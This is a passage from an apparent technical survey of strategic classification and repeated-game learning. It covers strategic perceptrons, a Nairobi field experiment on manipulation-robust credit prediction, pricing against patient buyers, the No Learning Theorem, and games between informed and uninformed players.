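For infinite classes, the bounds use the Littlestone dimension d, the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner can be forced to make when people can't move. If each person has at most Δ possible moves, deterministic learners may make at least on the order of dΔ mistakes. The paper proves that randomising can't improve on this order once T exceeds dΔ².

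A learner that chooses its classifier at random must draw it and reveal it before the person changes their features. Ahmadi and colleagues showed in 2023 that if people respond only to the probabilities, the learner's regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so its average error may stay above that of the best fixed rule however long it runs.

Often no hypothesis is perfect, so the learner tries to do nearly as well as the best one would have done if people had responded to it. The 2026 paper gives an algorithm whose regret is proportional to √(T ln n), which is as good as if nobody could change their features. The best previous bound grew roughly as T^(3/4). The earlier method learned only from rounds in which it accepted everyone. The new one also learns from every rejection, because rejected people still have their original features. Those who could have been accepted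 by changing their features would have done so, and the others had no reason to change them.

### Learning from the people who were turned away

*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) presents a learning method based on this fact. The method learns a linear classifier, which gives each feature a weight and accepts people whose weighted total is high enough. The perceptron is a classic algorithm that adjusts the weights after each mistake. If people respond strategically, it can cycle forever and keep making mistakes, even when a perfect linear classifier exists. Balcan and Beyhaghi's version is also active, meaning that the learner chooses whose correct label to find out. This saves money when an expert has to review an application to provide each label.

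In their model, acceptance is worth 1 to each person and moving costs c per unit of distance. People know the current rule and the learner knows c. They move the shortest distance that gets them accepted if this costs no more than 1, and otherwise stay where they are. The learner has a list of weights **v**, scaled to length 1, and accepts altered features **x** if

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x} \ge \frac{1}{c}.$$

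Suppose c is 2, so the bar is 0.5. Someone whose true total is 0.2 moves up by 0.3, at a cost of 0.6, and is accepted. Someone at −0.1 would face a cost of 1.2, which is more than acceptance is worth, so she doesn't move and is rejected. The learner accepts exactly the people whose true total is at least 0, as it would if it saw the true features and set the bar at 0. An accepted person who appears at exactly 0.5 could have started anywhere from 0 to 0.5, but when the learner rejects someone, it has seen her true features.

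The learner therefore asks for labels only from rejected people who are fairly close to the boundary. If one of them should have been accepted, it scales her features to length 1, giving **x̂**, and changes its weights to

$$\mathbf{v} - 2(\mathbf{v}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}})\,\hat{\mathbf{x}}.$$

A scaled total of −0.1 becomes +0.1. The paper has a plus sign here, which would give −0.3 instead. Ignoring accepted people loses nothing because, under the model's assumptions, true features are spread evenly through a ball centred on zero and the right boundary passes through the centre. Every wrongly accepted person therefore has a mirror image on the other side of the centre who is wrongly rejected and would move the boundary in the same way.

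With d features, the number of labels needed for an error of ε is proportional to d ln(1/ε), apart from slowly growing factors. Cutting the error from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent therefore only about doubles the number of labels needed. The number of mistakes made during learning, beyond those the best linear classifier would make, grows at a similar rate. The method also works if a small share of labels, somewhat below ε, don't fit any linear rule. Earlier strategic versions of the perceptron could fail when labels were even slightly inconsistent.

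All of this assumes that rejected people haven't changed their features to get accepted. An applicant who misjudges the threshold may raise her score and still be rejected. She may also have changed her features for another bank with a different rule. Either way, the learner would mistake false features for true ones. Labels are also hard to get, because a bank doesn't normally find out whether someone it rejected would have repaid. To find out, it has to pay for a review or lend to some applicants its rule would reject.

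### A field experiment in Kenya

The theorems take people's ability to change their features as given, but a real learner has to measure it. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured it in Nairobi. As far as they know, they were the first to test a manipulation-robust classifier on people with a real incentive to game it. They modelled their experiment on digital credit, in which an app decides how much to lend people based on how they use their phones. About 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time. In one case reported in 2015, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in a day.

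In their model, the learner pays each person α + βx, where x is some behaviour, such as the number of calls made in a week. The payment rises with every call, so nobody is simply rejected, and everyone has a reason to change. Someone who would naturally make x₀ calls, and for whom changing this costs ½c(x − x₀)², does best by making x₀ + β/c. With several behaviours, β becomes a list of rewards and c a matrix of costs C, and the change is C⁻¹β. If y is the payment that the learner would ideally make, a standard method fits α and β to natural behaviour. A strategy-robust rule fits them to the behaviour that they will cause, by minimising the average of

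$$\left(y - \alpha - \beta^\top(x_0 + C^{-1}\beta)\right)^2.$$

If changing features were equally hard for everyone, everyone would shift them equally, and the learner could adjust α to compensate. The problem is that it is harder for some people than for others, so someone who makes many calls may be the kind of person the learner is meant to identify, or may just find it easy to make calls.

In one simulation, changing behaviour was ten times as hard for half of the people as for the rest. A standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining on the altered behaviour reduced the error to about 1,500, but retraining again brought it back to 4,200, and it was still rising and falling after 1,000 rounds. The strategy-robust rule had an error of about 7. The learner has to commit to this rule, because a standard method trained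 on the behaviour the rule produces might choose a different one and restart the cycle.

In the experiment, 1,557 adults installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 aspects of how they used their phones. Each week, the researchers gave each person a randomly chosen challenge. Some weeks offered no incentive. In others, the app paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, so that the researchers could estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. In the final phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings for using a phone like a particular kind of person, such as a high earner. The researchers randomised whether a standard or a strategy-robust rule set the payment, and whether participants could see the formula. Average weekly payments were close to the size of a typical digital loan, $4.80.

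The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists the estimated cost of changing each behaviour. According to the model, a typical person paid one US cent per action would send about 29 extra texts a week, but make only about two extra calls and receive about one. Measures of variation, such as how much the length of someone's calls varied, were harder to change than averages. People who considered themselves good with technology found it easier to change their behaviour.

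The strategy-robust rules were more accurate on average than the standard ones. Showing people the formula made the standard rules perform 23 per cent worse, but the robust ones only 9.3 per cent worse. The robust rules therefore avoided an estimated 59 per cent of this drop in performance, though the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 22 to 96 per cent.

The benefit of a robust rule probably depends on what the learner wants to predict. The researchers' model predicted that, when people could see the formula, a robust rule would reduce the typical error in payments based on income from $3.88 to $3.59, but would hardly change the error in payments based on intelligence, from $4.99 to $4.98. The researchers paid cash prizes because financial regulations prevented them from making loans, and they counted only the weeks in which people accepted the challenge and uploaded their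 data. Borrowers with months to experiment and more at stake might find better ways to game the rule.

Such an experiment is expensive, so the researchers also asked people how they would respond to hypothetical rewards. A rule based on their answers achieved about four-fifths of the predicted improvement for income but none of it for intelligence.

### Gaming or real improvement

Sending more texts doesn't make people richer, so the participants in Kenya were gaming the rule. Other changes make people better qualified. For example, a student who studies harder to get into university may also be more likely to graduate. Filmus and colleagues distinguish gaming from improvement by the true label, which changes only when people improve.

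This affects which rule the learner should publish. In the opening example, extra points on a credit score didn't make anyone a safer borrower, so the right bar was 650. If people can instead raise their scores only by becoming safer borrowers, the bank should set the bar at 620. People who start between 590 and 619 will improve enough to clear it and will repay. With a bar at 650, the bank would turn them away and make people who were already safe borrowers do extra work. If half of every increase is real, the best bar is 635. Someone who starts at 605 can just reach it, and her true score is then 620.

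Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, studies classifiers for people who can both game the classifier and really improve, and how to set targets close enough for people to reach. Even when every change is a real improvement, a class of finite VC dimension can become unlearnable, as in an example by Attias and colleagues that Filmus and colleagues cite.

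A learner can't tell from old records alone whether raising a credit score makes borrowers safer or only makes them look safer. Past borrowers with a score of 630 may have repaid more often than those with 600, but this would be true in either case. To find out, a bank could help a random half of its applicants raise their scores, lend to both halves, and see whether those it helped repay more often.

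## A patient buyer, and what a learner gains by committing in advance

Unlike a source who deals with the learner only once, one who keeps coming back can act against her own interest today so that the learner treats her better later, as the advertiser who refused 46 prices in a row did.

Amin and colleagues study this situation as a game of T rounds. The seller first announces a pricing algorithm, which may be randomized and may use all of the buyer's past decisions. In each round the buyer sees a price between 0 and 1 and accepts or refuses it. She knows what the item is worth to her, but the seller never finds out. The buyer weights round t by γ_t, which never increases over time, and the sum of these weights is her horizon, T_γ. The seller weights every round equally.

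Ordinary regret is misleading here, as the advertiser's case showed. An algorithm with no regret is easy to fool because its guarantee means it must end up charging about the price that the buyer pretends is her limit. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed a stricter measure, policy regret, which accounts for how an opponent would have reacted to other choices. But a buyer who always refuses prices above one cent follows the same rule whatever the seller charged before, so policy regret equals ordinary regret and doesn't help. Strategic regret avoids the problem by using a truthful buyer as its benchmark.

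### Turning many sales into one

Amin and colleagues prove that, for any seller algorithm, strategic regret grows at least in proportion to the buyer's horizon. Their proof turns the series of sales into a single sale. The proof below is shorter and gives a better constant.

Suppose the buyer's value v is the same in every round and is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. In the single sale, she reports a value and the seller's computer works out the best plan for a buyer with that value, as in the proof of the revelation principle. It then picks round t with probability γ_t/T_γ and carries out whatever would have happened in that round. Her expected surplus is the plan's discounted surplus divided by T_γ, so reporting her true value is still best for her. Her expected surplus is also never negative, since a buyer can always refuse every offer.

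No such sale can earn more than 1/4 on average. Let q(v) be the probability that a buyer with value v gets the item, and u(v) her expected surplus. A buyer with a slightly higher value could copy her report and gain q(v) times the difference, so u rises at the rate q(v). The seller receives vq(v) − u(v), and averaging this over all values gives

$$\int_0^1 (2v-1)\,q(v)\,dv - u(0) \;\le\; \int_{1/2}^1 (2v-1)\,dv = \frac14.$$

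The seller reaches this limit by posting a price of 1/2. A truthful buyer would pay her full value, which averages 1/2. The average shortfall is therefore at least 1/4, so the shortfall must be at least 1/4 for some value v.

It remains to get from the single sale back to the T rounds. Let a_t be 1 if the buyer accepts the price p_t and 0 otherwise. The shortfall in the single sale, multiplied by T_γ, is the discounted sum of v − a_t p_t, while strategic regret is the same sum without discounting. Regret is therefore larger by

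$$\sum_t (1-\gamma_t)(v - a_t p_t) \;\ge\; \sum_t (1-\gamma_t)\,a_t(v-p_t).$$

The right-hand side is the buyer's surplus without discounting minus her surplus with it. This can't be negative. At every point the rest of her plan must be worth at least zero to her, because she could simply stop buying. Any losses she accepts therefore come before the gains that repay them, and removing the discount gives those later gains more weight. So for some value,

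$$\text{strategic regret} \ge \frac{T_\gamma}{4}.$$

Amin and colleagues' own argument gives a lower bound of T_γ/12 on the seller's loss. If the buyer is fully patient, T_γ equals T, and the loss per round never shrinks. Averaged over all values, the seller earns at most 25 cents a round, while a truthful buyer would have paid 50. The seller could have earned the same 25 cents without any algorithm by posting a price of 50 cents in every round.

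### Buyers in a hurry

The bound still allows learning when the buyer's horizon is much shorter than the seller's. Amin and colleagues expect this to be common in advertising. A film advertisement is almost worthless long after the release, while the website selling the space can wait for its revenue.

Their Monotone algorithm starts at $1 and multiplies the price by β after each refusal, like the seller in the opening example. The size of the cuts greatly affects what the seller earns. Suppose the advertiser's value is 80 cents, there are 10,000 rounds, and each round is worth 95 per cent as much to her as the one before, which gives her a horizon of 20 rounds. If each refusal cuts the price by 10 per cent, she refuses 13 times and then pays 25.4 cents a round, and the seller earns about $2,539. If each refusal cuts it by just under 1 per cent, holding out loses her a round's purchase and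 lowers the price very little. She refuses 40 times, compared with 23 for an honest buyer, and then pays 67.2 cents, and the seller earns about $6,690.

With β = √T/(1 + √T), Monotone's strategic regret is at most roughly proportional to T_γ√T. The seller doesn't need to know how patient the buyer is, but the guarantee is useful only if the buyer's horizon T_γ is short compared with √T.

When the buyer's value varies from round to round, the seller has to learn its distribution. Amin and colleagues' Phased algorithm does this in phases that double in length. In each phase, the seller first tries every price on a list, then charges the price that earned the most for the rest of the phase. The buyer has no reason to lie after the trials, because her decisions then affect no later price. During the trials, she would have to lie many times to change the result, and she would benefit only afterwards.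 Longer trials increase what she would lose by lying but leave the seller less time to profit from what it has learned.

If each price gets about L^α trials in a phase of length L, regret grows roughly as T^α + T_γ^(1/α). When the buyer's horizon T_γ grows as T^(1/4), the best choice is α = 1/2, which gives regret of about √T, compared with a lower bound of T^(1/4). The method also needs demand to change gradually with price. Otherwise, two almost identical prices could earn the seller very different revenues, while the buyer would hardly care which one she paid and would lose little by misleading the seller.

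Later work reduced the regret for a fixed value to the order of log log T, as *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2019) recounts. This grows so slowly that squaring the number of rounds adds only a constant. No algorithm can improve on this order, even against an honest buyer. The method discourages refusals by offering a refused price many more times before lowering it, and it never goes below a price the buyer has already accepted.

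A refusal then gives the seller an upper limit on the buyer's value, v, even if she is lying. Suppose she has accepted a price of 40 cents and now refuses 50, and the seller will offer 50 cents for 100 rounds before trying anything lower. Accepting would give her at least v − 50 cents. Refusing can give her at most v − 40 cents in each round from the 101st on. With a discount factor of 0.95, those rounds together are worth 0.118 times as much as one round today, so she can gain by refusing only if v is at most 51.3 cents.

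Drutsa extends the result to auctions with several bidders, who are harder to analyse because none of them knows what the others will do. In each round, the seller deals with only one bidder by setting minimum prices too high for the rest.

### Reacting late

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turn these methods into a general recipe. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the learner ignores each response for D rounds. Everything that the response can change is then worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) to the source. She will never give up more than that now in order to mislead the learner. To keep this below ε, it is enough to have

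$$D \ge T_\gamma \ln\frac{T_\gamma}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the advertiser with a horizon of 20 rounds, a delay of 153 rounds is enough to ensure that she forgoes at most one cent. Her responses are then nearly honest, so the learner needs an algorithm that tolerates small errors.

Binary search shows how this works for a buyer with a fixed value. In an ordinary search, the seller would start at 50 cents and, if the buyer accepted, conclude that her value is at least 50 cents. A cautious seller allows for an error of 25 cents and concludes only that her value is at least 25. Each test then removes a quarter of the remaining range instead of half. Between tests, the seller waits, charging a price low enough that the buyer is sure to accept. This price approaches her value as the range narrows, so waiting costs the seller less and less. Total regret grows as log T + T_γ log T_γ, so the buyer's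 patience adds a separate term instead of multiplying the log T term.

A cruder way to introduce the delay is to run D copies of an algorithm in turn, each using every D-th round, but that can multiply the regret by D. If the learner doesn't know how patient the source is, it can run copies with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on. When their results conflict, it relies on the copies with longer delays, whose data are more reliable.

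The recipe also works for the classifiers of the previous section, where regret grows as T^(3/4), and for security games, in which a defender divides guards among n targets and an attacker picks one. Small errors can do more harm in security games, because an attacker who is almost indifferent between two targets loses almost nothing by misrepresenting her preference, while her choice may matter greatly to the defender. Haghtalab and colleagues avoid this by keeping the final allocation slightly away from such points of indifference. Their algorithm needs a number of observed attacks roughly proportional to n, whereas earlier methods needed about n³ even when the attacker was myopic.

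The recipe depends on the source being much less patient than the learner, which isn't always true. In *Learning in repeated auctions*, Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2021) point out that most companies buy online advertising through intermediaries, which may bid against the same seller's prices billions of times a day. If an intermediary takes part in a million auctions a day and has a horizon of just one day, limiting its deceit to one cent an auction requires a delay of about 18 days. Amin and colleagues cite evidence from Edelman and Ostrovsky that bidders for search advertising behaved strategically and that this reduced the seller's revenue.

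### When both sides are equally patient

The lower bound for patient buyers holds for some value, which the seller can't predict. Even if the seller knows the distribution of a patient buyer's value, and that value never changes, no pricing policy earns more on average than posting the best single-round price for ever. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this result the No Learning Theorem.

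Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be 8, 35 or 96. A price of 8 always sells and earns 8 per round. A price of 35 sells with probability 2/3 and earns 23⅓ per round on average, while a price of 96 sells with probability 1/3 and earns 32. The best policy is therefore to post 96 in every round, even if the buyer keeps refusing. A seller who could learn the value from an honest buyer and then charge it would earn almost 46⅓ per round on average.

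The proof again replaces the series of sales with one sale, in which the seller picks a round at random. Roger Myerson had already shown that no honest single sale to one buyer can earn more than the best posted price. The seller learns from the first round whether the value is 96, but it can't use this knowledge without changing what the buyer does.

For example, suppose there are two rounds, and the seller opens at 96 and cuts the price to 35 after a refusal. The buyer with a value of 96 gains nothing by accepting 96 and gains 61 by waiting, so she waits, and the seller earns 11⅔ per round. To make her buy at once, the seller would have to charge her at most 65.50 in each round. She would then buy twice and the middle buyer, with a value of 35, would buy once, for an average of 27⅔ per round. The seller loses more by lowering the price for the top buyer than it gains by selling to the middle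 buyer.

Albert and colleagues trace the idea back at least to Baron and Besanko (1984), who found that a regulator dealing with a firm over two periods faces a one-period problem if the firm's private information stays the same. This result does not hold if the information changes, and Battaglini (2005) showed that the best long-term contract then varies over time.

*Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (Vanunts and Drutsa, 2018) proves that the theorem still holds if both sides discount the future in the same way, but that a constant price is no longer the best policy if either side is more patient than the other. A less patient seller does best by asking for all the money in the first round. If the buyer's horizon is 20 rounds, the seller's is 10, and one buyer in three accepts a price of 96, posting 96 in every round is worth 320 to the seller, while selling the whole series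 in advance for 20 × 96 = 1,920 is worth 640. If the buyer is less patient, the best policy has no general formula. Vanunts and Drutsa computed it numerically for several cases and found that it earned more than the constant price.

### A seller who cannot keep a promise

Posting 96 forever requires commitment. After a refusal, the seller knows that the value is 8 or 35, so cutting the price to 35 would raise its expected revenue in the next round from 0 to 17.50. A buyer who foresees the cut will refuse 96. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In the classic analyses by Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) and by Laffont and Tirole (1988), a firm produces less than it could because good results would lead to more demanding targets.

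In the two-round example, if only the buyer with a value of 96 accepts the first price, the seller can identify her and charges her 96 in the second round. If she refuses, her second price is 35, so she accepts the first price only if it is 35 or less. In one equilibrium, the seller opens at 35 and only she buys. The seller then charges her 96 and offers everyone else 35, and its revenue averages 27⅔ per round over the two rounds. The seller identifies the top buyer with certainty, but earns less than if it had promised in advance to ignore her first answer.

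### When lying costs something

Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is a special case. In their modified version of the example, the values are still 8, 35 and 96, but the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61. The seller can also announce a lottery over these prices, and the buyer must then decide whether to buy before the price is drawn. The best fixed policy charges 22 with probability two thirds and 61 with probability one third. The average price is 35, so buyers who value the item at 35 or 96 buy, and the seller earns 23⅓ per round.

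Over two rounds, the seller can do better by charging 61 first and switching to the lottery after a refusal. The top buyer gains 35 each time she accepts 61, or 70 in total. If she refuses the first time, she gains only 61, so she accepts. The middle buyer waits for the lottery, and the seller earns (122 + 35)/3 over the two rounds, or 26⅙ per round.

Adapting now works because refusing costs the top buyer 35 and the middle buyer nothing. At a price of 96, refusing would have cost the top buyer nothing either. The seller still earns less than the 32 it would earn if it could charge 96, so the example doesn't contradict the No Learning Theorem.

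The gain also depends on how long the price cut lasts. Suppose a refusal in the first of three rounds brings the lower price in the other two. The top buyer then gains 122 by refusing once and only 105 by accepting three times, so she refuses. The seller earns about 15.6 per round, less than under the fixed policy. To use a longer cut, the seller must require more refusals first. Over seven rounds, it can offer the lottery in the last four to a buyer who has refused a price of 61 in each of the first three. The top buyer then gains 245 by accepting in all seven rounds and 244 by refusing in the first three, so she accepts, and the seller earns 27 per round.

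Watching what people do can even be better than asking them. Another example from Albert and colleagues can be told as a story about smuggling. A smuggler has contacts on either the northern or the southern route, with equal probability. On the route where she has contacts, she earns 1 if the patrol is elsewhere and 0.5 if it is there. On the other route, she earns 0. The patrol scores 1 when it is on the route she takes. If it asks which route she uses, she has an incentive to name the wrong one, and the patrol can't score more than 0.5 on average.

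If the patrol instead goes wherever she went last time, a northern smuggler can draw it south only by going south herself for a round. She earns 0 in that round and 1 in the next, which is no better than earning 0.5 twice. She may as well stay on her own route, and the patrol then scores 1 in every round after the first. In the paper's version, the patrol moves south for good after a single southern trip. This fails with more than two rounds, because one southern trip would leave the northern route clear for the rest of the game.

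### How much a learner can gain

Albert and colleagues give a general condition under which adapting helps. There must be a group of types whose best responses to the learner's best fixed strategy don't overlap with those of any type outside the group. If the learner would choose a different strategy for this group alone, then some adaptive policy beats the fixed one in a long enough game. No such group exists in ordinary pricing, because the best price leaves one type indifferent between buying and refusing, so that type's best responses overlap with everyone else's.

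The policy in their proof plays the best fixed strategy until the last round, then switches to the group's strategy if every response so far has suited the group. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the switch can raise the learner's total by at most 1, or an average of 1/T over T rounds. With 1,000 rounds, that is at most 0.001 per round. The proof also assumes that a member of the group who would dislike the switch would have to lie in every round to prevent it, but a single false response is enough.

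A different rule solves both problems. Let the learner go by the majority of responses, and use the group's strategy in the last k rounds. If each false response costs a source at least g, changing the majority costs her at least about g(T − k)/2, and she can gain at most k by doing so. Honesty is then safe as long as

$$\frac{k}{T} \le \frac{g}{2+g}.$$

With g = 0.1, the learner can use its knowledge in nearly 5 per cent of rounds, however long the game lasts. The gain per round no longer vanishes, but it may still be small. If half of all sources belong to the group and the better strategy earns an extra 0.2 against them, the gain is about 0.005 per round.

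Albert and colleagues then ask how often their condition holds in games with random payoffs. They assume that the payoffs of different types are independent and favour no particular response, and that the learner has no action that is best whatever the source does. They prove that the probability of the condition failing falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of types.

The main step shows that one response is unlikely to suit everyone. The learner strategies for which a type prefers one response to another lie on one side of a plane. With m learner actions, n random planes through the origin divide the space into

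$$2\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

regions, although there are 2ⁿ ways to choose a side of each plane. By symmetry, every choice is equally likely. With five actions and 20 types, only 10,072 of 1,048,576 choices correspond to a region, so the probability that a given response could suit all 20 types is below 1 per cent.

But if the best fixed strategy mixes several actions, at least one type is indifferent between two responses, and that type can link groups that would otherwise be separate. The proof finds a group whose best responses differ from those of this one type, whereas the condition requires them to differ from those of every type outside the group. When only two responses are available, as in pricing, an indifferent type always breaks the condition. The theorem's rate therefore doesn't follow from the proof as it stands.

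Simulations provide more direct evidence. Albert and colleagues generated 100 random games of each size and counted how many met the condition. The table gives the results for games with five learner actions.

| Types | 5 responses | 10 responses | 15 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 56 | 73 |
| 3 | 53 | 85 | 91 |
| 4 | 65 | 90 | 95 |
| 5 | 71 | 94 | 98 |

Learning can also help in games that fail the condition, such as the one with prices of 22, 40 and 61, so these counts are probably too low. But the counts come from games with randomly drawn payoffs, and real conflicts of interest may be more like pricing, where every type wants the same thing from the learner.

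Albert and colleagues also computed the best adaptive policies for small games. In 50 random games with two types, the learner's average payoff rose from 0.90 with one round to 0.93 per round with two and 0.95 with three. Asking for the source's type and playing a fixed strategy would have earned 0.93. In a security game with two targets, the payoff rose from 0.50 with one round to 0.588 per round with five. These gains are much larger than those the proof guarantees, but learning may account for only part of them. A learner that can commit to a policy over several rounds can also reward a source later for cooperating now, which would help even if the learner already knew the source's type.

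The best policy is hard to compute. The solver took about an hour on each random four-round game and did not finish five-round games within three hours. A simpler policy that adapts only to the first three responses earned 0.96 per round in ten seven-round games.

All these results assume that the learner knows how common each type is and wants a high average payoff. Balseiro, Kim and Russo (2021) considered a learner who instead wants the best guarantee against the worst possible distribution of types. They proved that such a learner can do no better than by using a fixed mechanism, under two assumptions that Albert and colleagues' games also satisfy.

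## Repeated games between an informed and an uninformed player

In the last section, the learner announced its policy and the source adapted to it. Often neither side can commit to a policy in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask whether a learner who starts out knowing less than its opponent can catch up by playing the same game repeatedly. Most earlier work found that it can, but studied opponents who considered only the current round or followed some other fixed pattern. If both sides plan ahead equally well, the learner sometimes cannot catch up.

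### Choosing an algorithm instead of an action

In their model, chance picks one game from a prior that both players know, and the players then repeat that game for T rounds. Before the first round, each player gets a private signal of some precision p. The signal is the real game with probability p, and otherwise it is a new draw from the prior. With two equally likely games, a signal of precision 0.9 is therefore correct 95 per cent of the time. A fully informed player has a precision of 1.

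Each player then chooses a learning algorithm, which is a plan for what to do in every round given her signal and everything she has seen, including her own payoffs. Two algorithms are in equilibrium if neither player could raise her average payoff over the games in the prior by switching to another algorithm while the other player keeps his. Gains that vanish as T grows don't count. This test is demanding because a player may switch to any algorithm, including one that acts as if her signal had been different.

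The benchmark for each player is her average Stackelberg value across the games in the prior.

### Why knowledge is enough for the informed player

The first theorem is that every prior has an equilibrium in which a fully informed player gets her Stackelberg value in every game. She works out the best strategy to commit to and plays it in each round, although nothing binds her to it. The learner uses an algorithm with no swap regret.

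Ordinary regret compares a player's total payoff with that of the best single action. Swap regret considers each action separately and asks what the player would have gained by replacing it with another one wherever she used it. If the learner played y_t in round t against the strategy x_t, and U is the learner's payoff, its swap regret is

$$\max_f \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[U(f(y_t), x_t) - U(y_t, x_t)\bigr],$$

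where f names a replacement for each action. An algorithm has no swap regret if this amount, divided by T, goes to zero whatever the opponent does.

Suppose the opponent plays Left in 50 rounds and Right in 50. The learner answers every Left with X and every Right with Y, earning 2 each time, or 200 in total. A third action, Z, earns 3 against Left and nothing against Right. Playing Z throughout would have earned 150, and playing X or Y throughout 100, so the learner has no ordinary regret. But replacing every X with Z would have earned 250, so its swap regret is 50.

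In the proposed equilibrium, the informed player's strategy never changes, so the learner adds to its regret whenever it doesn't best respond. The share of such responses must therefore go to zero, and the informed player gets her Stackelberg value. The learner can't gain by switching algorithms, because no algorithm does better against a fixed strategy than best responding to it.

Against a learner with no swap regret, she can't earn more than her Stackelberg value on average by varying her strategy, apart from an error that vanishes over time. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved this in 2019. Take all the rounds in which the learner gave some answer y, and let x̄ be the average of her strategies in those rounds. Because the learner has no swap regret, y is a best response to x̄, up to the vanishing error. Her average payoff in those rounds is therefore what she would get by committing to x̄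 and receiving y in return, which can't be more than her Stackelberg value. The same is true for every answer the learner gives, so the limit also holds for her average over all rounds.

If the learner is indifferent between two actions, the informed player can break the tie in favor of the one she wants by mixing in a little of another strategy. This works as long as no other action or mixture of actions is at least as good for the learner as that one, whatever the informed player does. With the best-known kinds of algorithm, the informed player's average shortfall over T rounds then shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

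Having no ordinary regret doesn't give a player the same protection. In some games, no equilibrium includes common no-regret algorithms such as EXP3, which favours actions that have done well so far. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli showed that two algorithms with no swap regret can be in equilibrium only if the one-round game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, which some games lack.

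### A contractor who pretends to have no choice

The second theorem shows that for any precision below 1, there is a prior under which no equilibrium gives a learner with at most that precision its average Stackelberg value against a fully informed opponent. The proof uses two equally likely games. The informed player chooses A or B, the learner chooses C or D, and each cell lists the informed player's payoff first.

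| | Game 1: C | Game 1: D | Game 2: C | Game 2: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 16/γ, 1 | 16/γ, −32/γ | 1, 1 | 0, −32/γ |
| **B** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

Here γ is (1 − p\*)/(1 + p\*), where p\* is the highest precision the learner's signal may have. If the learner has no signal, γ is 1 and the large payoffs are 16 and −32.

The payoffs could describe a contractor and a client who must settle on a file format. The contractor can use her own format (A) or the client's (B), and the client can prepare for hers (C) or insist on his own (D). In Game 1 she is tied to her own format, which earns her 16 whatever he does. In Game 2 she is flexible. He would like her to use his format, which would give him 2, but he loses 32 if he insists on it while she uses hers. His payoffs are the same in both games, so he can't tell from them which game he is in.

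If the client knew the game and could commit, he would prepare for her format in Game 1 and get 1. In Game 2 he would insist on his own format. She would give in, because she would get 0.1 instead of 0, and he would get 2. His average Stackelberg value is therefore 1.5.

Suppose some equilibrium gave him that much when he has no signal. Three claims follow:

- In Game 1, the pair (B, D) is rare. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that it occurs in at most an eighth of rounds in the long run, since the contractor could otherwise gain by always choosing A. She can make this change in Game 1 alone, so in fact she must choose A in almost every round of that game.
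- In Game 1, the pair (A, D) is also rare. If it occurred in a share r of rounds, the client's average over both games would be at most 2 − 17r. He can be sure of at least 0 by always choosing C, so r is less than an eighth.
- In Game 2, the pair (B, D) is very common. The client gets at most about 1 per round in Game 1, so he can average 1.5 only by getting 2 in almost every round of Game 2.

The contractor therefore earns only about 0.1 per round in Game 2. If she instead acted exactly as she would in Game 1, the client would see the same behaviour and the same payoffs as in that game, so he would respond in the same way. In at least seven eighths of rounds, she would use her own format while he prepared for it. She would earn at least 0.87 per round, so the original algorithms weren't in equilibrium.

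The same comparison shows that the client can't average more than 1. Suppose he insists on his own format in a share r of the rounds in Game 1, which lowers his payoff there by 33r compared with preparing for hers. A flexible contractor who pretends to be tied then earns 1 − r. In Game 2 she will therefore accept (B, D) in at most a share r/0.9 of rounds, and each of those rounds brings him only 1 extra. He loses about 30 times as much by insisting as he gains, so he does best by never insisting, which gives him 1 in both games and requires no learning.

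In Game 1, A always earns the contractor more than B, which violates the paper's assumption that no player has such an action. The second theorem still holds because its proof doesn't need that assumption.

### A tip that is usually right

Suppose the client gets a tip about whether the contractor is flexible, and the tip is right 95 per cent of the time. The large payoffs in the theorem's games are then 304 and −608. If he insisted on his own format whenever the tip was "flexible", he would average 1.95 per round in Game 2 but −29.45 in Game 1, where the tip would mislead him one time in twenty.

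The client could insist at first and back down if the contractor held out, but then a flexible contractor would hold out too. His tip is "flexible" 95 per cent of the time when she pretends to be tied, but only 5 per cent of the time when she really is. Anything he does only after that tip could therefore be 19 times as common when she pretends as it is in Game 1. Multiplying the large payoffs by 19 makes insisting so damaging in Game 1 that it remains uncommon even when she pretends.

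### Knowing the game and being unable to use it

In these games, the client may learn nothing from the contractor's behaviour. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues then change the games so that the client finds out which one he is in but still can't benefit from knowing.

In the story, the contractor's format now comes in two almost identical versions. She slightly prefers the first if she is tied to her own format and the second if she is flexible. The client does slightly better by preparing for the version she uses. In one equilibrium she always uses the version she prefers, and he learns to prepare for it. He can then infer which game they are playing from his own best response, and in the long run he becomes certain of it. He still gets only about 1 per round. If he used his knowledge to insist on his own format in Game 2, a flexible contractor would switch to the first version, losing almost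 nothing, and he would no longer know which game they were playing.

The result is different if the client learns the same thing from another source. Suppose a trade register also reports whether the contractor is tied, and its reports become certain over time. The client can play his Stackelberg strategy for whichever game the register currently indicates, while the contractor uses a no-swap-regret algorithm. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that these strategies form an equilibrium that gives the client his full Stackelberg value in every game. The proof is the one for the informed player with the roles reversed, and the register's early mistakes don't affect the long-run average. This works because the contractor can't change the reports. If the register's accuracy stayed below some level short of certainty, the second theorem would apply again.

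### When neither player is fully informed

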